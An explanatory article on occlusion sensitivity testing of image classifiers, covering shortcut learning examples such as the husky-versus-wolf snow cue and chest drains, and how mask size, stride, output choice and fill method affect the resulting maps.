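# Occlusion sensitivity tests for image classifiers, and the husky-versus-wolf snow shortcut

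## Image classifiers, shortcuts and the question an occlusion test asks

An occlusion test shows which parts of an image a classifier's output depends on. The tester hides part of the image, runs the classifier again and records how much the output changes. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when a grey patch covers the dog's face but barely changes when the patch covers the lawn, the score depended on the face. Repeating this across the image produces a map of which parts affect the output most. The test is useful because a classifier can give right answers for reasons that no longer hold when the photographs change, and the usual way of grading classifiers often misses this.

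### From pixels to scores

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a grid of numbers, and returns one score per class. In a University of Michigan lecture, Johnson (2022) writes it as $f(x, W)$, where $x$ is the image and $W$ is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the lecture's example, the image is 32 by 32 pixels with three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in all, and the function returns ten class scores. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a larger classifier on 1.3 million photographs. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returns scores for 1,000 classes.

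A forward pass is one run of a classifier from input image to output scores. The weights stay fixed during the pass, so the same image always gets the same scores unless the classifier has deliberate randomness. Any difference in scores between two passes must therefore come from a difference between the images, and every occlusion test relies on this.

The raw score for a class is its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and it doesn't mean much until one compares it with the logits of the other classes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

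$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. A classifier with a single yes-or-no output uses the sigmoid instead, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. (With two classes, the softmax is just the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits.) Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, needed both: the sigmoid for whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, the softmax for which of three hospital systems it came from.

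It makes a real difference whether the tester records logits or probabilities. The slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course, contain a toy classifier small enough to check by hand. Its image has four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and its classes are cat, dog and ship. The dog logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

$$1.5 \times 56 + 1.3 \times 231 + 2.1 \times 24 + 0 \times 2 + 3.2 = 437.9$$

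The same calculation with other weights gives −96.8 for cat and 60.75 for ship. (The slide shows 61.95 for ship, which leaves out the constant.) After softmax, the probability of dog is 1 to more than 160 decimal places.

Setting the second pixel to zero lowers the dog logit by 300.3, to 137.6, while cat rises to 18.7 and ship falls to 3.0. Dog is still so far ahead that its probability is 1 to more than 50 decimal places. A tester would therefore find a large dependence on that pixel when measuring the logit but none when measuring the probability.

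Real classifiers don't have logits this far apart, but a milder version of the effect is common. With two classes, cutting the gap between their logits from 10 to 5 lowers the top class's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Conversely, the probability of dog can fall while the dog logit stays the same, because softmax depends only on differences between logits and hiding part of the image can raise the cat logit.

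### Shortcuts, and why held-out accuracy misses them

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but not in the conditions where people will use the model. For example, a chest X-ray of a collapsed lung may also show the drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a classifier for collapsed lungs, and many of the cases it had missed had no drain. They then measured the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. Patients with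 a drain were already being treated, so the ones a doctor would want the classifier to find are those without.

Ordinary testing didn't show this because the training and test images come from the same collection. The standard procedure is to set aside a random portion of the images, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out portion. This catches a classifier that has memorised its training images, but a random split puts any accidental pattern in the collection into both portions. If the cue and the label agree in every image, a classifier that goes by the cue and one that recognises the object will give the same answer on every held-out image, so no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish them.

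Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a case like this from pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Sorting the pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would give the right answer every time. A small network trained on them did very well on held-out pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, so it had been using position. Telling the rules apart required pictures unlike those in the training set, which are called out of distribution.

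In real collections the cue rarely matches the label perfectly, so the held-out images include some counterexamples. But a classifier that relies only on a cue that matches the label 95% of the time still scores 95%. Held-out accuracy can even be higher for the classifier that does worse on data from elsewhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two text classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. They trained one on the raw posts and the other on posts from which they had removed many of the features that wouldn't generalize. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% to 69.0%).

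The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues shows where such a gap can come from. Their model trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, one with 34.2% of X-rays positive for pneumonia and the other with 1.2%. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays pooled from both systems, but 0.815 at a third system. The second estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because the third system had only 39 positive X-rays. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861, and when tested within each of the two original systems separately, the model scored 0.805 and 0.733. So the model probably didn't read lungs any worse at the third system. Telling hospitals apart had raised its pooled AUC considerably, and that couldn't help when all the X-rays came from a single new hospital.

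Studying the training images can reveal an accidental pattern but not whether a particular trained model relies on it, because models trained on the same images can learn different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that were identical except for the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines things like the starting weights. The models performed equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.

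The problem persists in newer and larger models. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that classify an image by matching it against short text descriptions. Two of them scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes. They also tested the models on composite pictures of cars in which the background and a second object could both point to the wrong type of car, and took each model's accuracy on the combination it handled worst. By that measure, the same two models scored 86.4% and 31.2%. ImageNet accuracy isn't quite held-out accuracy here, since these models weren't trained specifically for the benchmark, but people use it to choose models.

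Splitting the test set by the suspected cue, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with drains, works, but someone must first suspect the cue and then label it in every image. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, repeated the drain comparison on a newer medical model and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. But they relied partly on drain labels from another classifier, and when they inspected five standout images, they found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

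X-rays with and without drains also come from different patients and differ in more than the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected better labels on the drained cases to explain some of the gap they found. A more direct test would be to cover the drain in one X-ray and run the classifier again.

### Object or surroundings

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus asked whether a model really identifies the object in a picture or is "just using the surrounding context". To find out, they covered different portions of the image with a grey square and watched the classifier's output.

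As they put it, the question sounds like a choice between two things, and it needn't be one. A classifier can depend on the cow and the grass at once, in different proportions from one photograph to the next. It's cleaner to ask about a single cue at a time, and Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write that version down:

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

Here $q$ is the cue, $c$ is the class the model predicts for the original image $x$, and $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same image with the cue removed. The test takes two forward passes, one for each image. A positive difference means that the cue was evidence for the class, in the sense that removing it reduces the model's support for that class. The predicted label doesn't have to change, since a classifier may rely heavily on grass and still predict "cow" when the grass is removed.

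An occlusion score is this same difference, where the cue is whatever lay under the grey square, though testers often record the probability rather than the logit. Wang and Lu try to keep the rest of the scene intact and discard image pairs where the edit leaves conspicuous traces. Occlusion loses this important safeguard because the grey square is itself a conspicuous trace, so some of the change in output may come from the square rather than from hiding the cue.

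$\Delta_q$ does not measure whether a cue is legitimate. Cows do mostly stand on grass, so grass helps predict them, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is in the eye of the beholder, even if people usually have firm expectations about it. An occlusion map can show that a classifier depends on a chest drain, but a person still has to recognize that the drain is not the collapsed lung.

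### What the tester needs access to

An occlusion test requires only a way to submit images and read the classifier's output. Ribeiro and colleagues call methods like this model-agnostic, meaning that they treat the classifier as a black box and so work on any classifier. In their formulation, the output can be a probability or just a yes or no for the class. With only a yes or no, hiding a region registers only if the answer flips. Probabilities are much better, and a tester can take their logarithms to recover the differences between logits, provided they haven't been rounded too much. Needing so little access matters most to outsiders. *UNBOX* (2026) uses the phrase "strict black-box setting" for the position of an auditor who has neither the training data nor the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way from pixels to scores.

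Other methods need access to the model's internals, and some of these use gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel changes, and computing it directly requires the weights. In the toy classifier above, the gradient of the dog logit at the second pixel is 1.3. Multiplying that by the pixel's value of 231 gives 300.3, exactly how much the logit fell when the pixel was set to zero. This works only because the toy classifier is a plain weighted sum. A deep network is nonlinear, so its gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole region is hidden. Gradients are faster to compute, though, because one backward pass gives the gradient at every pixel, whereas an occlusion map needs a new forward pass for each hidden region.

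Some methods use the network's internal activations. To find which parts of an X-ray identified the hospital it came from, Zech and colleagues took the activations of their network's last convolutional layer, which form a 7 by 7 grid over the image, and computed a hospital probability for each cell. Zeiler and Fergus recorded both the classifier's output and the total activation in one of the network's internal feature maps as the grey square moved. Only the second measurement requires access to more than the model's predictions.

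The husky-versus-wolf classifier, the shortcut example that people retell most freely, comes from research on black-box explanation methods. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using photographs with snow behind every wolf and behind no husky, to see whether people would detect the fault. They showed people explanations from LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses, rather than sliding a square over the picture. It is easy to overlook that the classifier was bad by design. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment when they describe a "high performance system" that calls any canine in the snow a wolf.

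## Sliding a mask across the image

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image, hiding one part at a time. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this the simplest of the methods that alter an input and measure how the prediction changes. Their survey covers attribution methods, which assign parts of an input a share in the model's output.

The mask is the shape, here a square, that marks which pixels the tester hides. The fill is whatever replaces those pixels, such as plain grey. The stride is the number of pixels the mask moves at each step.

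### The procedure

The tester picks an image, a class to ask about, a mask size, a stride and a fill, and then does the following:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and record its output for the class.
2. Put the mask in the top left corner and replace the pixels under it with the fill.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record its output for the same class.
4. Subtract the second output from the first. The difference is the occlusion score for that position.
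5. Restore the hidden pixels, move the mask by one stride, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mask has crossed the whole image.
6. Draw each score at the position where the mask lay. The result is the occlusion map.

Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the path as left to right and top to bottom with a fixed step. The order makes no difference, because every altered image starts from a fresh copy of the original. As a formula, the score at position $p$ is

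$$\phi_p(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{\setminus p})$$

where $f_c$ is the output for class $c$ and $x^{\setminus p}$ is the image with the mask at $p$. Unlike with $\Delta_q$, nobody has to suspect a cue beforehand, but the squares also take no notice of where objects begin and end.

As with $\Delta_q$, a positive score means that the region supported the class. A negative score means that hiding the region raised the output, either because the region had counted against the class or because the fill looked like evidence for it. Each map applies to only one class. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, the second pixel's occlusion score is +300.3 for "dog" but −115.5 for "cat". PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a photograph whose top three predictions include both a dog class and a cat class, and computes attributions for each separately.

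A score of zero is harder to interpret. It means that hiding this region, at this mask size and with everything else visible, didn't change the output. Sarpong and Commey note that occlusion measures only what a patch adds when all the other features are present. The classifier may still use the region when something else is missing.

Readers also need to know whether high or low values on a map mark the regions that mattered. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class at each position of the square, so low values, in blue, mark those regions. The 2021 code of MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, does the same. Other testers calculate the change from the score for the uncovered image and then rescale it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, a 2026 paper, shifts some of its maps until no value is negative and then makes each one sum to 1 to compute how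 spread out it is. After the shift, zero no longer means "no effect", and the reader can't tell regions that supported the class from regions that opposed it.

### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus showed results for three photographs. The version of their paper published in 2014 gives the correct labels as Pomeranian, car wheel and Afghan hound. For each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activation in one feature map. A feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. From the 256 maps in the fifth layer, they chose the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

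In the first photograph, that feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the map's activation and greatly lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". The top label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face, which was the best evidence for the dog, and left a ball in view.

The second photograph shows a car with text on it, and the class is "car wheel". The text activated the chosen feature map most strongly, but the class score depended most on the wheel, as it should. The third photograph contains several objects. Its strongest feature map picked out faces, while the probability of "Afghan hound" depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute these differences to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once. A tester who had looked only at the strongest map would have drawn the wrong conclusion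 about both photographs.

They concluded from these results that the model "is localizing the objects within the scene", and later in the paper that it is "not just using broad scene context". The word "just" makes the second claim quite modest, and the maps support it for these three photographs, but they can't support much about the model in general. Zeiler and Fergus don't say how they chose the photographs. Even if they had drawn them at random, three out of three would be weak evidence, because a classifier that relied on the object in only 37% of photographs would pass all three tests about one time in twenty. Their paper also shows the network responding to surroundings, since another fifth-layer feature map responds to grass in the background of photographs whose foreground objects have little in common.

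The test is still useful, because a single map can show that a classifier depended on something it shouldn't have in that photograph. But a map that reveals no such problem is no evidence of how the classifier will handle the next photograph.

### Five dog faces

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network treats left eyes in different dogs as the same kind of thing, even though it isn't explicitly designed to match parts across images. They took five randomly drawn pictures of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. They then compared how this changed each picture's feature vector, the list of a layer's activations.

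For dog $i$ and layer $l$, let $\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$ be the original feature vector minus the one from the covered picture. This is an occlusion score for every feature at once. They kept only the signs, which record whether each feature went down or up, and compared every pair of dogs:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\text{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\ \text{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

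$\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, which counts the entries where two lists differ. A low value means that covering the part changed the features in much the same way in every dog. For comparison they covered random parts of the dogs as well. The figures are averages:

| Part covered | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
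| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes score clearly lower than random parts. The nose also scores lower, but its range overlaps the range for random parts. In layer 7, all four rows score about the same. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds. They conclude that layer 5 establishes "some degree of correspondence", which is about as much as a test on five dogs can support.

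The gap could also arise because a feature that the mask leaves unchanged in both dogs counts as agreement. A mask that disturbs fewer features therefore scores lower, even if the network matches nothing between the two dogs. The 2014 version of the paper omits the experiment.

### Mask size

Zeiler and Fergus don't give the size or stride of their square, and both affect the map. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) showed the effect of size with two artificial pictures, each 224 pixels wide, of a tennis ball on a background of zeros. The ball was 19 pixels across in one and 84 in the other. They ran the sliding test on both pictures with masks 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide.

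For the large ball, the maps from the three smallest masks were blank. A 29-pixel mask hides about an eighth of the square that the ball fits into, and the classifier could still recognize the ball from the rest. Someone who saw only those maps might conclude that the ball didn't affect the "tennis ball" score, even though the picture contained nothing else.

The small ball had the opposite problem, because the marked region grew with the mask until it was larger than the ball. A 53-pixel mask completely covers a 19-pixel ball at 35 positions along each axis, and covers at least part of it at 71. If the map shows each score at the centre of the mask, the marked region will be between 35 and 71 pixels wide, depending on how much of the ball the mask must hide before the score falls.

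The mask should be roughly the size of the cue, but the tester usually doesn't know that size, because the test is meant to find the cue. PyTorch's tutorial recommends a mask large enough to change the object's appearance. That helps when the cue is the object itself, but it's less useful when the cue is a small chest drain or a field of snow. It makes sense to try several mask sizes and see which features of the map persist across them.

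Bansal and colleagues also measured the effect of mask size on maps of ordinary photographs. They used 1,735 ImageNet images that all four of their classifiers got right. With a stride of 3, they compared each image's map from a 29-pixel mask with its maps from the other four mask sizes. The maps changed more with mask size than maps from two other attribution methods did with the settings tested for them. Two of the classifiers were trained to resist small changes to pixels, but their sliding-square maps weren't significantly more consistent.

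Changing the mask from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps looking almost identical. But when Bansal and colleagues used the maps to locate the main object, the accuracy for a single image varied by about 10% of its average. Papers commonly report averages over a whole dataset, which don't show this variation.

### Stride and overlap

The stride affects only which positions get a score, not the score at any one position. With a stride as wide as the mask, the squares tile the image without overlapping, so a cue that straddles two tiles is never fully hidden. A shorter stride fixes this but needs more forward passes. A stride longer than the mask leaves strips of the image untested. The documentation for xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow* warns about these strips, and Captum, the attribution library in PyTorch's tutorial, requires a stride no longer than the mask.

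Published settings vary widely. The table lists settings from the tutorial, the defaults of two software tools, an example in the documentation of Xplique (another attribution library), Fleuret's lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, and *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026). The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number of mask positions that cover a pixel well inside the image.

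| Source | Mask width | Stride | Positions covering a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| Xplique | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| MONAI | 15 | 1 | 225 |
| Fleuret | 32 | 2 | 256 |
| PyTorch | 45 | 9 | 25 |
| xaitk-saliency | 50 | 20 | 4, 6 or 9 |

The last row is uneven because 20 doesn't divide 50, so some pixels spend more time under the mask than others.

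When masks overlap, each pixel has several scores, and software packages handle them differently. MONAI keeps one score per mask position and draws it at the centre of the mask. If the stride is longer than 1, it interpolates the pixels in between, so a smooth slope on the map may contain only a few measurements. Captum and *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* both give each pixel the average of the scores from all the mask positions that covered it.

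Suppose only one pixel in a row matters, hiding it lowers the output by 1, and the mask is 5 pixels wide and moves 1 pixel at a time. Five mask positions cover the important pixel, and each scores 1. Plotting each score at the mask's centre gives a flat block 5 pixels wide. If each pixel instead gets the average score of the masks that cover it, the important pixel gets 1. The pixel next to it gets 0.8, because four of the five masks that cover it also cover the important pixel. The next pixels out get 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which makes a peak 9 pixels wide, centred on the important pixel. Averaging therefore makes the centre of a cue easier to find but its edges harder to find. With either method, a cue one pixel wide looks at least as wide as the mask.

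The borders of the image need care too. Captum starts with the mask flush against the corner, so at PyTorch's settings the corner pixel's value is the score from a single mask position, while pixels further in get an average of 25 scores. Captum may also cut off the last mask in a row if it doesn't fit. MONAI centres the mask on each pixel and cuts off whatever hangs over the edge, so a mask centred on the corner pixel covers only 64 of the usual 225 pixels. When a mask is cut off, a cue near the border can get a lower score because the mask hid less of it.

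### Probability, logit or top label

The tester must also decide which output to record. Sarpong and Commey define $f$ as the logit, and Xplique's formula also uses the logit. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability. MONAI's documentation describes the map as showing probabilities, but the code stores whatever the network returns, so a network that ends in logits produces a map of logits.

The choice of output score can even reverse the sign of a region's contribution. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows this with a picture of a train, using an attribution method that works backwards through the network instead of hiding parts of the image. The passenger car and the locomotive both contribute positively to the raw score, or logit, for "passenger car". But the locomotive contributes negatively to a quantity based on the ratio of class probabilities, because it is evidence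 for the rival class "locomotive". The same reversal could occur in an occlusion test, where hiding the locomotive would lower the logit for "passenger car" but could lower the rival logit further, and the probability of "passenger car" would then rise.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that work on attribution methods often fails to distinguish clearly between probabilities and logits. In its tests of other families of methods, some did better with probabilities and others with logits, though the difference shrank as the number of classes grew.

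An invented classifier makes the arithmetic visible. It's much simpler than the husky-versus-wolf classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained, and its numbers have nothing to do with theirs. It divides a photograph into three tiles of snow and one region containing the animal, and its logit for "wolf" is

$$z = -3 + 2(s_1 + s_2 + s_3) + 0.2a$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are 1 if the corresponding snow tile is visible and 0 if the tester has hidden it, and $a$ does the same for the animal. The sigmoid turns $z$ into the probability of "wolf", and the label is "husky" whenever that probability is below one half.

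| Hidden | Logit | Drop in logit | Probability | Drop in probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | | 0.961 | | wolf |
| The animal | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.953 | 0.008 | wolf |
| One snow tile | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.769 | 0.192 | wolf |
| Two snow tiles | −0.8 | 4.0 | 0.310 | 0.651 | husky |
| All three snow tiles | −2.8 | 6.0 | 0.057 | 0.904 | husky |

A mask the size of one tile produces only the second and third rows. The top label is "wolf" at every position, so a map of top labels is a single colour and suggests that no region matters. The probability map correctly points to the snow, with a drop of 0.19 for each snow tile and almost none for the animal. But the drops for the three snow tiles add up to only 0.58, while hiding all the snow at once lowers the probability by 0.90. Someone who added up the tiles would conclude that over a third of the probability comes from somewhere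 else.

The missing part comes from the sigmoid, which is nearly flat close to 1. Hiding the three tiles one after another lowers the logit by 2 each time, but it lowers the probability by 0.19, then 0.46, then 0.25. Each single-tile test starts from the full image, on the flat part of the curve, so the probability falls by only 0.19 each time. The logit drops do add up to the joint drop of 6. They also give a snow tile ten times the weight of the animal, which matches the formula, while the probability drops give it about 23 times the weight.

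The logits add up here because the classifier is a plain sum, but they may not in a deep network. If any single tile of snow could supply all six points alone, hiding the tiles one at a time would give each a score of zero, whichever output the tester recorded.

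## What replaces the hidden pixels

A tester can't delete pixels from an image, only replace them. The network that Zeiler and Fergus tested is convolutional, which means that it slides small filters over a complete grid of numbers, and a grid with a hole in it isn't a valid input. Something has to fill the hole, and the classifier responds to that too. An occlusion score is therefore a sum of two effects:

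$$\phi_p(x) = \big[f_c(x) - f_c^{\text{absent}}\big] + \big[f_c^{\text{absent}} - f_c(x^{\setminus p})\big]$$

Here $f_c^{\text{absent}}$ is the output the classifier would give if it could classify the image without the region. The first bracket is the effect of losing the region, which the tester wants to know. The second is the effect of the fill. The test measures only their sum, and no agreed definition of $f_c^{\text{absent}}$ exists that would separate them. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions about what a feature's absence means.

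In the MathWorks blog post *Network Visualization Based on Occlusion Sensitivity*, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, correctly labels a photograph of a man playing a French horn. Adding a grey square 71 pixels wide, which covers about a tenth of the image, changes the label to "notebook". The post suggests that the square looks like a notebook to the network, and adds that the hidden region must be important. Both may be true, but the new label doesn't show how much each contributed. When the same square covers the player's head, the label remains "French horn", so the square alone doesn't always produce "notebook".

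### Plain colours

The four-pixel classifier shows how much the replacement colour can affect the occlusion score. Its dog logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, so replacing pixel $i$'s value $x_i$ with $r$ gives a score of $w_i(x_i - r)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Pixel value | Weight for "dog" | Score, black fill (0) | Score, grey fill (128) | Score, white fill (255) |
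|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1.5 | 84.0 | −108.0 | −298.5 |
| 231 | 1.3 | 300.3 | 133.9 | −31.2 |
| 24 | 2.1 | 50.4 | −218.4 | −485.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three pixels all support "dog" when the fill is black and count against it when the fill is white. The classifier hasn't changed, and both sets of scores are correct, because each score measures the effect of replacing a pixel with a particular colour. A pixel that already has the fill's colour scores zero whatever its weight, so a black square is a poor way to test whether a classifier uses a dog's black nose.

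Black is popular because people assume that inputs near zero are neutral. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the choice arbitrary when the mask covers only part of the image or the model adds constants to its sums. Grey usually means the average colour of the training images. Many networks subtract that average from every pixel before the first layer, which turns a grey patch into zeros. Filling a patch with zeros therefore makes it grey if done after the subtraction and black if done before.

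A hidden region can also be filled with its own average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels). Six used one colour for every superpixel, one drew a random colour for each, and one gave each superpixel its own average. Using each superpixel's average hid less information from the classifier than the other methods, and the gap widened as the superpixels got smaller. This makes sense because many small patches, each in its own average colour, form a mosaic of the original image.

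### Blur and noise

Blur has the same weakness. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation model, and filled the outline in four ways. One fill was generated by an inpainter, a network that completes missing parts of images. They then measured how often the Inception-v3 classifier still predicted the right class.

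| Fill inside the bird's outline | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring an image leaves a lot of information that a classifier can use. On another 2,000 photographs, the average probability for the target class was still 0.32 after the entire image was blurred, compared with 0.001 by chance.

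The rest of the table is harder to interpret. Agarwal and Nguyen take low accuracy as a sign that a fill has removed the bird's features, and by that standard noise is the best of the four. But noise can also lower accuracy by disrupting the classifier's response to the rest of the picture, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that the features are gone. Their mask also followed the bird's outline, so the silhouette stayed visible under blur, grey and noise. An accuracy of 8.9% is far above chance for a picture with no bird in it. Some of those correct answers may come from the surroundings, which would be a real dependence and not an artifact of the fill.

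### Sampling from what the surroundings make likely

Instead of picking one fill, a tester can average over many. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed this into a method called prediction difference analysis, starting from earlier work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. They treat the hidden patch as unknown and average the classifier's output over what it might have contained:

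$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}) = \sum_{x_w} p(x_w \mid x_{\setminus w})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}, x_w)$$

Here $x_w$ is a possible content of the patch and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the rest of the image. The first factor is how likely that content is, given the rest. The second is the classifier's probability for class $c$ with that content in place. The score, called the weight of evidence, compares this average with the original output:

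$$\text{WE}_w = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}$$

Suppose the original probability is 0.9. Five of ten sampled fills leave it at 0.9, and the other five lower it to 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, and the weight of evidence is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6.

Nobody can sum over every possible patch, so Zintgraf and colleagues drew ten samples for each position. They first took samples from the same position in other photographs, which ignores the surroundings. They compared these with samples from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, which predicted a patch 10 pixels wide from the 14-pixel patch around it. Samples from the normal distribution gave maps that concentrated more on the object. Samples from other photographs gave high scores to pixels that were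 easy to predict from their neighbours, as in a picture of a saxophone.

With the second source, a patch scores high only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues intended this because they regard predictable pixels as redundant. But it could be a serious problem when the cue is a large, even area. A patch in the middle of a snowfield is easy to predict, so its sampled replacements will look like more snow and its score will be close to zero, even if the classifier relies only on snow.

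Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) later applied the idea to video in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*. Their version estimates the normal distribution from patches around the hidden area, because they think a uniform fill may sometimes cause meaningless changes.

### Generated content

Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to improve their method. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used the same average but drew the fills from an inpainter. To compare fills, they hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs, assuming this shouldn't destroy the evidence for the class. The classifier gave the right class a higher probability with fills from two generative networks than with average colour, blur or noise.

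Agarwal and Nguyen ran the sliding-square test with both a grey square and one filled in by an inpainter. They slid a 53-pixel square across 1,000 photographs and measured its effect when it lay outside the box around the object. At those positions, the grey square changed the predicted probability by 0.09 on average, and the generated fill changed it by 0.04. So about half of the grey square's effect there came from its grey colour.

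In one of their examples, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the right class. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, while greying out patches of the background lowered it to 0.003. Much of the drop probably came from the grey patches themselves, because the probability fell less when generated content filled the same places. The grey patches alone could mislead a tester looking for a shortcut into concluding that the classifier relied on the background more than on the car.

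Generated fills have their own problems. Chang and colleagues point out that the method can be no better than the generative model. Agarwal and Nguyen found that their inpainter removed birds convincingly, but when they used it to replace the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks there. This is a problem for shortcut testing, where the tester often wants to remove the background. An inpainter may also put the cue back, since more snow is a very plausible fill when some snow is still visible around a wolf.

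Some of the evidence that generated fills give better maps is also weak for this purpose, because both papers check whether the highlighted area matches a box that people drew around the object. A perfect map of a classifier that relies on snow would highlight the snow and fail this check. Chang and colleagues partly recognize this: one of their maps highlights the net around a fish, and they suggest that the classifier was using the net.

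### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues measured how fills affect a classifier's answers in general. They call errors that come from the filled area, rather than from what remains of the image, missingness bias. They cut 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches each, with each patch 16 pixels wide, and removed more and more of the patches. For a ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black.

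They compared it with a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer converts each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so a tester can drop the hidden patches' tokens without replacing them.

With half the patches black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look like a picture with black squares scattered over it. Its label often changed even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions bore little relation to the original content. The transformer kept its original label until much more of the image was black, and its new label was usually related to the original. For a photograph of a flatworm with patches missing,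 the ResNet's predictions included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", and the transformer's were "flatworm" and "sea slug".

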